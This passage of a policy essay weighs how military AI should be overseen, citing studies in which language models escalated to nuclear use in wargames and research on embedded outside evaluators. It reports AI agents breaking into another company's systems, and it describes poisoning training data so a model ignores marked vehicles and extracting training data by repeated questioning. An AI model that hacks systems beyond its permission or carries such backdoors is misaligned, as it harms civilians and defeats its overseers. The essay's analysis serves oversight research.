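The 95% may be too high. Payne counts every action at or above the level of tactical use, which appears to include threats of strategic strikes that nobody carried out. The rules also rewarded aggression. The player who took the more aggressive action gained territory, and enough territory won the game. Conceding would have given territory away, so the models' refusal to concede may show that they understood the game rather than that they would never back down in a real crisis.

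*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used a simpler test with far more answers. (Benjamin Jensen also co-wrote the plan for the Army to support AI labs.) The researchers wrote 151 scenarios and varied the countries and wording to make 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered each prompt five times, producing about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, a model could choose not to escalate, to threaten conventional or nuclear force, or to use either one.

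Depending on the model, 8% to 23% of the escalation answers were nuclear threats or strikes, and under 2% were strikes. Choosing at random would have given 40% and 20%. Jensen and colleagues didn't collect human answers, so we can't tell whether the models were more aggressive than officers would be. The models were also inconsistent, giving the same answer all five times for only 43% of the escalation prompts. For 24%, the answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. On average, the models chose nuclear threats or strikes 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States, though some of this difference may reflect the countries' real policies.

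In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) gave nine models a single decision, presented as a move in an academic game. Only the model's side had nuclear weapons, and launching them would win immediately without retaliation. Each model faced three scenarios in four languages, 30 times each. When its side was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of the English runs and none of the Japanese ones. Four other models, including GPT-5.2, launched at least 83% of the time in every scenario and language.

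GPT-5.2 took part in all three experiments, and its behaviour depended heavily on the set-up:

| Set-up | What GPT-5.2 did |
|---|---|
| Payne's games without a deadline | Reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 17% of games |
| Payne's games with a deadline | Reached that level in every game |
| Multiple-choice questions about a crisis | Chose a nuclear strike in under 2% of answers |
| One decision in English, with certain victory and no retaliation | Launched in 100% of runs |

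These rates therefore can't predict how often a deployed system would recommend a nuclear strike. Such a system would have its own instructions, documents and tools, and people would decide what to do with its advice. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), another simulation study, explicitly doesn't claim that its results apply directly to how states behave. Users also differ in how readily they trust a machine. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares people at the US Military Academy with the general public and concludes that training can reduce automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much. Training may not always be enough, since staff reportedly relied on Maven to catch outdated intelligence before the strike on the school in Minab.

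Much of this work follows *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024). In that study, five models ran eight imaginary countries for 14 turns in three scenarios, with ten runs of each. Nuclear attacks made up at most 0.21% of actions by the four models with safety training, and about 7% of actions by GPT-4-Base, which had no safety training. The models are now long out of date, and Rivera and colleagues called the study a proof of concept.

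In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated the scenario that starts without a conflict, using one small model and ten runs per setting. Telling the model to think about de-escalation lowered its average escalation score by 57%, and making its output less random lowered the score by up to 48%. They concluded that calls to restrict such models in national security were premature.

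That is encouraging, but it also justifies inspection. If a short instruction can halve escalation, another could probably increase it, and outsiders can't read the instructions on a classified network. An overseer would have to test the exact system officers use, ask each question many times, and repeat the tests after every update. Jensen and colleagues also call for independent evaluation of each system as its users have set it up.

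### Who pays for failure

Sullivan's main argument is that when military AI fails, most of the harm falls on taxpayers and civilians rather than the armed forces. One of his examples is the Test in Ukraine programme, which lets foreign companies try out weapons at the front. Its head promotes it by saying companies don't have to wait months for testing permits, but Ukrainian soldiers and civilians are at risk if the weapons fail.

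Commercial AI can also harm people who didn't buy it, such as job applicants whom a hiring program rejects unfairly. But those applicants can sue, while the family of someone killed in a foreign war usually has little chance of compensation.

A stronger objection is that this problem isn't specific to AI. Sullivan himself cites military researchers who found that misidentification caused about half of the incidents of civilian harm between 2007 and 2012, long before today's models. The argument may therefore support closer oversight of all military force. It also supports only an overseer that is independent of the buyer, because an office inside the Pentagon would have many of the same incentives.

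### Civilian rules that affect defence by accident

Military exemptions don't fully protect armed forces from civilian AI rules, according to Cheverton, whose paper the AI company PrimerAI sponsored. She describes three ways in which those rules could hamper defence:

- **Fewer or more expensive products.** Limits on police surveillance, for example, could shrink the market for tools that intelligence agencies also buy.
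- **Court rulings.** Outside military operations, judges might apply civilian liability law to the armed forces.
- **Hidden costs and risks.** Suppliers may pass on the cost of complying with the rules, and a public register of AI models could help spies learn what military systems run on.

These are plausible risks, but a separate military overseer would do little about any of them. The rules would still apply to the companies that supply the armed forces, and the overseer couldn't change court rulings. Cheverton doesn't recommend separation either. She wants defence officials to help write civilian rules and to use the same technical standards where possible, partly because military and civilian aircraft that use AI may have to share airspace.

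Officials need someone to represent them in those negotiations, which a defender of separation could cite as a reason for a separate overseer. But that job belongs to the defence ministry, because an overseer that lobbied for its own armed forces would already be partly captured by them.

### Protecting open research

Simmons-Edler and colleagues also want separate rules to protect civilian science. Because armed forces can quickly adapt civilian AI, governments may try to control the research itself by restricting publication or scientists' travel. Officials who can't tell which work is dangerous may restrict too much. A university that mixes military and civilian work could also lose control over whom it hires and what it publishes. In a war, its computers might become lawful targets, since Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions allows attacks on civilian objects that contribute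 effectively to military action.

They propose special rules only for systems that need modern AI to function and use it to help select targets or advise on lethal force, whether or not a person supervises the system. Their examples include Maven, which Directive 3000.09 doesn't treat as an autonomous weapon. They also want universities and companies to disclose military funding and keep military staff, models and computers separate from civilian ones.

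However, a definition of weapons wouldn't stop a worried government from restricting the research that leads to them. A dedicated military overseer might make matters worse if it decided it had to monitor that research too. Simmons-Edler and colleagues also want civilian AI researchers to help write and test the military rules, but researchers who worked on secret systems would have to accept limits on what they could publish.

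### How an overseer could be captured

Sullivan comes closest to applying capture to military AI. He notes that legal accountability in national security often involves deferring to the executive's own assessments, and that officials have an incentive to describe new technology as effective and lawful. The rest of the objection is inferred from how a separate overseer would probably work.

The overseer would depend on the armed forces for test data and access to bases. Many job candidates with both security clearance and knowledge of weapons would come from the armed forces or their contractors, and some would hope to return. Secrecy would also make it easier to approve a system than to reject it, because few outsiders would learn of a lenient decision, while a refusal would immediately annoy senior officers and their allies in Congress. A general regulator that annoyed them would still have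 support from people who care about its work on hospitals and banks.

But a general regulator might defer to the armed forces because it didn't understand their systems. AI companies could also capture it, and several of the largest supply the Pentagon. In many countries the real alternative to a separate overseer is a defence ministry that checks itself, so even an imperfect outside body could be an improvement.

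Congress could make capture less likely by funding the overseer directly, having another agency grant its clearances, and requiring it to publish how many systems it rejects. The overseer should also recruit from civilian laboratories. The record of the nuclear weapons plants suggests that these safeguards would achieve little if the overseer could only give advice or if the president left its seats empty.

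### Separate rules or a separate institution?

| Argument | Does it support separate rules? | Does it support a separate institution? |
|---|---|---|
| Armed forces may lawfully inflict harm | Yes, for weapons and targeting | No, a general regulator could apply them |
| Inspectors need clearance | No | Partly, but a cleared division would also work |
| Enemies try to deceive military AI | Yes, for tests against a skilled opponent | Only so far as the results must stay secret |
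| Models give unstable advice in crises | Yes, for repeated tests of the system in use | No |
| Others pay for failure | Yes, for example a duty to count civilian harm across many strikes | Yes, if it is independent of the buyer |
| Civilian rules hamper defence by accident | No | No |
| Separation protects open research | Yes, if they are narrow | No |

The case for separate rules is much stronger than the case for a separate institution. The best argument for a separate institution is that the overseer needs both security clearance and independence from the buyer. A military-only agency could meet both needs, but so could a cleared division of a general AI regulator, which would probably be harder for the armed forces to capture and would stay closer to civilian research. The United States has no general AI regulator, so Congress would have to create one or set up a military-only agency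 instead.

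## Can military and commercial AI be kept apart?

Overseeing military and commercial AI separately requires a way to tell them apart, and the main objection is that the same AI is used for both. In March 2026 Anthropic's Claude was ranking targets in Maven while the company sold other versions of it to the public. Bego points out that commercial cloud services also support military AI, so the hardware overlaps too. Much of the training data comes from the public web, and some of the same engineers work for both kinds of customer. If nobody can tell military from commercial AI, two overseers might duplicate each other's work on some models and each assume that the other was checking the rest.

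### Impossible or necessary?

Dasdan (2025) concludes in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, a working paper, that restricting military AI while permitting civilian AI is "structurally impossible", because they are "identical technologies with different deployment contexts". A country that wanted to stop one would have to stop both, at a ruinous cost to its economy. Dasdan compares AI with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons on eight points, and calls the mixing of economic and military uses the decisive obstacle to controlling AI. Civilian power stations use low-enriched uranium, while a bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, so inspectors can learn something about a nuclear programme's purpose by measuring its material, but they have nothing comparable to measure in a model's weights.

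This is a good argument about arms control, where each country would have to find a rival's hidden programmes. A domestic overseer has an easier job because it can legally demand files and is trying to supervise military AI rather than stop it. It can also base different rules on the different "deployment contexts". Governments apply different rules to a pickup truck carrying vegetables and one carrying a machine gun, even though the engine is the same.

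Dasdan also overstates how alike the technologies are. Software that guides a missile by radar has little in common with a chatbot. But the overlap is greatest for general-purpose models, which the Pentagon wants in use within 30 days of their release.

In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024) argue for nearly the opposite conclusion, that military AI may need to be insulated from commercial foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. Their main reason is security. Developers train these models on vast amounts of web material, so an enemy can plant altered examples where the developers will collect them. For example, planted pictures could teach a model to ignore any vehicle with a certain mark on its roof. The model could still pass every ordinary test, and an army that adapted it would inherit the flaw.

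Makers of military equipment are supposed to be able to trace its parts and development from start to finish. Nobody can trace the billions of web pages used to train a model, or all the people whose ratings of its answers helped to train it. The US Navy's chief information officer has also advised against commercial models for operational use because of their "inherent security vulnerabilities", though the Pentagon has since moved towards using them.

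Khlaaf and colleagues also worry that models can leak their training data. An attacker can sometimes recover parts of it by questioning a model repeatedly, without obtaining the weights. If the data included people's addresses, habits or photographs, a foreign intelligence service could use them to choose targets. The researchers therefore want limits on personal data in commercial training, a legal duty to trace how military AI was made, and a study of whether armed forces could build their own models without commercial sources.

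They concede that military-only models would still make mistakes and could still leak. Such models would also be expensive if they had to match commercial ones. The Pentagon would need computing power on the scale of OpenAI's, as well as researchers, most of whom work elsewhere.

A program that recognises vehicles in aerial photographs doesn't need to generate text. Khlaaf and colleagues note that narrow models can do a particular military job better than general ones, and the makers of a small model could document every picture they trained it on. Insulating military AI from commercial models therefore makes more sense for targeting than for the memos and slides that staff produce on GenAI.mil. But the military would lose the ability to question a targeting system in plain language, which is much of the appeal of the commercial models.

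### Leakage in both directions

Civilian rules affect armed forces through the products they buy. The EU's AI Act exempts military use, but its requirements for makers of general-purpose models still affect the models that defence ministries buy. Cheverton, who worked at Britain's Ministry of Defence for 15 years, says such exemptions are porous at best. She warns that privacy and copyright laws could limit training data, rules on data transfers could hamper joint projects between allies, and antitrust cases could break up important suppliers.

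These are forecasts, and she doesn't offer a case in which a civilian AI rule has cost an army something it needed. Some of the effects might also be desirable. A privacy law that makes a surveillance product less powerful may be doing exactly what legislators wanted. (PrimerAI, which sponsored her paper, has an interest here. Khlaaf and colleagues describe its advertisements for software that writes targeting reports from public sources.)

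Civil liberties groups worry more about military tools passing to police and border agencies. An army may train AI on secret data, or on data about people who never agreed to its use, while under the AI Act, makers of high-risk civilian systems are expected to document their data. Aljosa Ajanovic of the digital rights group EDRi told Besliu that checking a system when it enters the civilian market is too late, because by then regulators cannot fully examine how its makers collected the data and trained the model. He also says agencies routinely use tools built to detect terrorism against street activists.

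The public evidence that military AI tools pass to police forces is weaker than the concern about it suggests. Besliu's best-known examples are two face recognition companies, Clearview AI and Corsight. Clearview reportedly works closely with the US immigration agency ICE, and an Israeli military intelligence unit has used Corsight's software to help identify potential targets. Together, these examples show companies selling one controversial technology to different arms of the state, which is a separate problem for two-track oversight. Neither shows an army's tool passing to a police force.

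The spread of military AI into civilian use would also be hard to notice. The European Defence Fund is paying for FaRADAI, an €18 million project on AI for places where military data is scarce, and EU-GUARDIAN, a €13.5 million project to automate the response to cyberattacks on military networks. Companies involved in both also develop dual-use AI. One of them, Hensoldt, says it has not used its mission computers or military sensors for civilian purposes. But the European Commission says the fund covers only research and development, and no EU institution has the authority to track the systems after the projects end.

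### Four places to draw the line

A government that wants two tracks could divide AI by developer, by model, by use or by network. Each has some precedent:

| Dividing line | How it works | Closest precedent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Each company answers to one overseer, depending on its main customers | The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic, which applies to the whole company | The largest AI companies sell to everyone |
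| Model | Officials class each set of weights as military or civilian | The military-only models that Khlaaf and colleagues discuss | An adapted model could count as old or new |
| Use | The rules depend on what the AI is doing | The EU's AI Act | Users can change the purpose without telling anyone |
| Network | The rules depend on which computer system runs the AI | American rules for national security systems | Users can move the AI to another system |

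Suppose a country has one overseer for civilian AI and another for military AI. A company sells a general-purpose model to the public. On its own office computers, a defence contractor adapts the model to pick out vehicles and armed people in drone video. The army installs the adapted model on a classified network and uses it to recommend targets. Two years later, the contractor sells the same adapted model to a border force, which runs it on an unclassified network to find people crossing at night.

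The table shows which overseer would be responsible at each step:

| Step | By developer | By model | By use | By network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company sells the public model | Civilian | Civilian | Civilian | Civilian |
| The contractor adapts it | Military | Disputed | Military | Civilian |
| The army selects targets with it | Nobody | Military | Military | Military |
| The border force uses it | Nobody | Military | Civilian | Civilian |

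Dividing AI by developer leaves the largest gap in oversight. The military overseer would supervise the contractor, but the army and the border force didn't develop the tool, so nobody would supervise how they used it.

Classing models as military or civilian works well until someone adapts one. Suppose a contractor turns a civilian model into a targeting tool. If the tool counts as the same model, the civilian overseer has to judge something it may not have clearance to see. If it counts as a new model, someone has to decide how much change makes a model new. The Pentagon already has this problem. Simmons-Edler and colleagues note that Directive 3000.09 requires a review after a substantial update but doesn't define "substantial". A threshold based on compute wouldn't help much, because adapting a model usually takes far less compute than training it. If officials class the tool as military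 and a border force also uses it, the military overseer has to oversee that use too, with rules that concern air strikes rather than the rights of travellers.

Dividing oversight by network is the easiest rule to apply, because officials can look up which system a program runs on. But it puts the contractor's work on a targeting tool under the civilian overseer if that work was done on an ordinary office network. The border force could also escape the civilian rules by moving its tool to a classified network.

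Dividing AI by use fits the example best, because the overseer changes when the people at risk change. But it still leaves nobody responsible for what happens between the steps. The company tested its public model, but the contractor may have removed some safeguards, and neither the company nor the civilian overseer would see the new version. The army might learn that the tool mistakes farm implements for rifles at dusk and keep that secret, leaving the border force to discover the error for itself. If the contractor trained the tool on secret drone video, selling the tool would let many more people try to extract pieces of that video by questioning the tool.

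Existing law would cover only part of this. In the EU, the contractor would have to comply with the AI Act because it would be selling a civilian product, but the duties for high-risk uses such as border control don't start until December 2027. In the United States, the border agency would follow the rules for the government's own civilian AI, unless the tool counted as part of a national security system. When the army used the tool, lawyers and commanders would check individual targets, but the tool wouldn't need the senior review that an autonomous weapon gets.

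Dividing oversight by use would therefore require a rule for models that change purpose. Anyone who moved a model from civilian to military use, or the reverse, would have to notify both overseers and pass on the test results. If the army wouldn't release its results even to cleared staff at the civilian overseer, the contractor couldn't sell the tool for civilian use.

### Common tests and separate supervision

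Because military and commercial users share the same models, a layered design would divide oversight into two stages. Every frontier model would go through the same safety tests, whoever planned to use it. A separate supervisor would then examine the systems that armed forces build from these models and how they use those systems.

The United States has a weak version of the common layer. On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives from six AI companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes as voluntary. The companies promise to monitor their models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee everything. Business Standard's *US AI accord* says the accord neither appoints a common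 auditor nor specifies a testing method, so two companies could both comply and still produce results that can't be compared.

The accord mentions cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical threats and models that hack into systems without permission. Khlaaf and colleagues complained in 2024 that policy focused on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and neglected surveillance and targeting, the military uses that already put civilians at risk. Their complaint applies to the accord too. Common tests could also measure how easily someone can extract personal data from a model, and how many of its safeguards still work after a contractor adapts it. The tests should also cover any frontier model that the Pentagon trains for itself. The accord doesn't cover such models because only the companies made commitments in it.

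Shared tests would benefit the armed forces in some ways. Cheverton, who favours common technical standards, says defence ministries could save money by reusing civilian tools for assessing risk and safety. NATO's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board has been developing a certification standard for responsible AI, though NATO can't make its members apply it.

When military and commercial systems share a model, they also share its flaws, and armies may not want to report them. If a military tester finds a pattern that stops a popular model from detecting objects, telling the developer would protect the army's own systems and every civilian user, but it would also help any rival that uses the same model. Some officials would prefer to keep quiet and exploit the flaw. A law on layered oversight would have to specify who decides whether to report a flaw and how long they can wait before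 telling the developer.

### What outside assessors can see

Anthropic and OpenAI let outsiders into their laboratories in autumn 2026, after news that OpenAI's AI agents had broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators need to be experts in how tests can go wrong and independent of the company, which includes owning none of its shares. Anthropic's main evaluator is METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

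CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* gives the terms of METR's access at Anthropic. The terms for Apollo at OpenAI come mainly from UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* and from Apollo's own announcement, which thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
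| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Internal systems, roughly as Anthropic's own risk assessors have | Selected models, code, training data and test results |
| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Anything outside the agreed claims, models and periods, and some information that OpenAI considers too sensitive |
| Publication | No veto, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions | Independent conclusions, but OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information |

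These terms could have been worse. METR can publicly dispute a redaction, and OpenAI can't ask Apollo to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. But Apollo can talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved, and it can publish what they say only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says only two of OpenAI's four assessors seem able to talk to employees, and none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replies in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that embedded assessment has no established standards yet and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

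The number of auditors is another limit. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He points out that large banks, which Anthropic uses as a comparison, have whole teams of resident examiners. Krell's industry sells audits, but his point about staffing is hard to dispute.

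### Could they inspect military AI?

The assessors could do much of the work in the common layer, and some are already doing it. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR is examining OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward), Goodfire is analysing models during training, and Transluce is looking for gaps in the company's own tests. None of these assignments concerns military use.

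Assessors of military AI couldn't get the access they need from AI companies. Anthropic keeps customer data off limits, presumably including the Pentagon's, and can't read the Pentagon's prompts itself. The assessors would have to work inside the Pentagon or its contractors, and only the government could let them in.

With that access, cleared assessors could do the technical part of the job by testing the exact version that officers use, searching for planted flaws, reading the records of what the system recommended and repeating the tests after each update. That would restore some of the expertise that the Pentagon's test office lost in its reorganisation. Lawyers and officers, rather than these assessors, should judge whether the harm from a strike was excessive, and preferably they wouldn't report to the commander responsible.

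The Pentagon shouldn't copy OpenAI's list of approved employees. The officials who described Maven's role in the bombing of the school in Minab spoke anonymously, and a list chosen by their superiors might well have left them out. METR has proposed that AI companies allow private interviews with staff. Assessors would need the same right at the Pentagon, and the people they interviewed would need legal protection.

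Congress would have to give the assessors a right of access to systems, records and people that the defence secretary couldn't withdraw. It would also have to give someone the power to act on their findings, probably a public body such as a security-cleared division of a general AI regulator, because a private nonprofit answers to its board and not to voters. The assessors would supply evidence, and the public body would decide whether a targeting system could enter service. Without that power, the body could do little more than advise, like the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. The law would also have to settle what the assessors could publish. They might give Congress a full secret report and, as Apollo can do at OpenAI, tell the public how far the missing evidence limited their conclusions.

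The Pentagon took 18 months to vet Anthropic for top-secret work, more than four times as long as Apollo's whole project at OpenAI. An outside team would therefore have to start the process long before its work was needed. An agency other than the Pentagon should grant the security clearances, because the Pentagon could end an awkward investigation by cancelling them. Officials would have reason to be careful about sharing secrets with outside assessors. METR had two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed its public systems for weaknesses. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive, but an organisation that held details of weaknesses in American targeting software would attract much more skilled attackers, so the assessors should do this work on government computers in government buildings.

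**Funding.** METR raised commitments of about $71 million for all its projects in the six months to August 2026. That is a lot for a nonprofit, but about 5% of the value of the Maven contract. If Congress set aside 1% of the $12.5 billion that the Pentagon wants for AI and command systems in its regular 2027 budget, the assessors would have $125 million a year. Congress would have to pay them directly to keep them independent of the Pentagon. The shortage of qualified people might be harder to fix than the lack of money, because the same few organisations would also be inspecting the laboratories.

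### Objections from both sides

Defence officials would object first to the delay. Common tests needn't add much delay if companies finish them before releasing a model, but testing a targeting system properly would often take longer than the Pentagon's 30 days. Congress could limit the second layer to systems that help select targets or advise on the use of force, which would exempt office chatbots. It could also allow temporary use in an emergency, though officials who oppose any slowdown would probably still object.

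They might also say, as they did about Anthropic, that outsiders should not limit lawful military operations. That argument is weaker here because elected legislators would write the limits and the assessors would enforce them. Secrecy is a better objection, since every additional person who knows how to defeat a weapon is a risk and no clearance process catches every spy. That risk is easier to justify for a few targeting systems that armies use thousands of times than for every experimental drone.

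Critics of military AI would worry that the design makes dangerous systems look respectable. Khlaaf and colleagues cite research suggesting that attackers can always find a way around a foundation model's safeguards. If so, passing a test shows only that the assessors didn't find one, and a commander might trust the system too much. Assessors could reduce this danger by publishing error rates and known weaknesses instead of a simple pass.

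Ajanovic wants prohibitions and human rights protections for military AI itself, so that safeguards apply before a tool reaches civilians. Simmons-Edler and colleagues, who favour testing, would also ban AI from making nuclear launch decisions and from giving orders to soldiers. Tests can't replace such bans, because a democracy might not want some systems even if they work perfectly. Assessors can measure how often a tool for tracking every protester in a city picks the wrong person, but not whether the city should have one. Legislators would have to forbid such uses by name and require assessors to report them whether or not the software worked.
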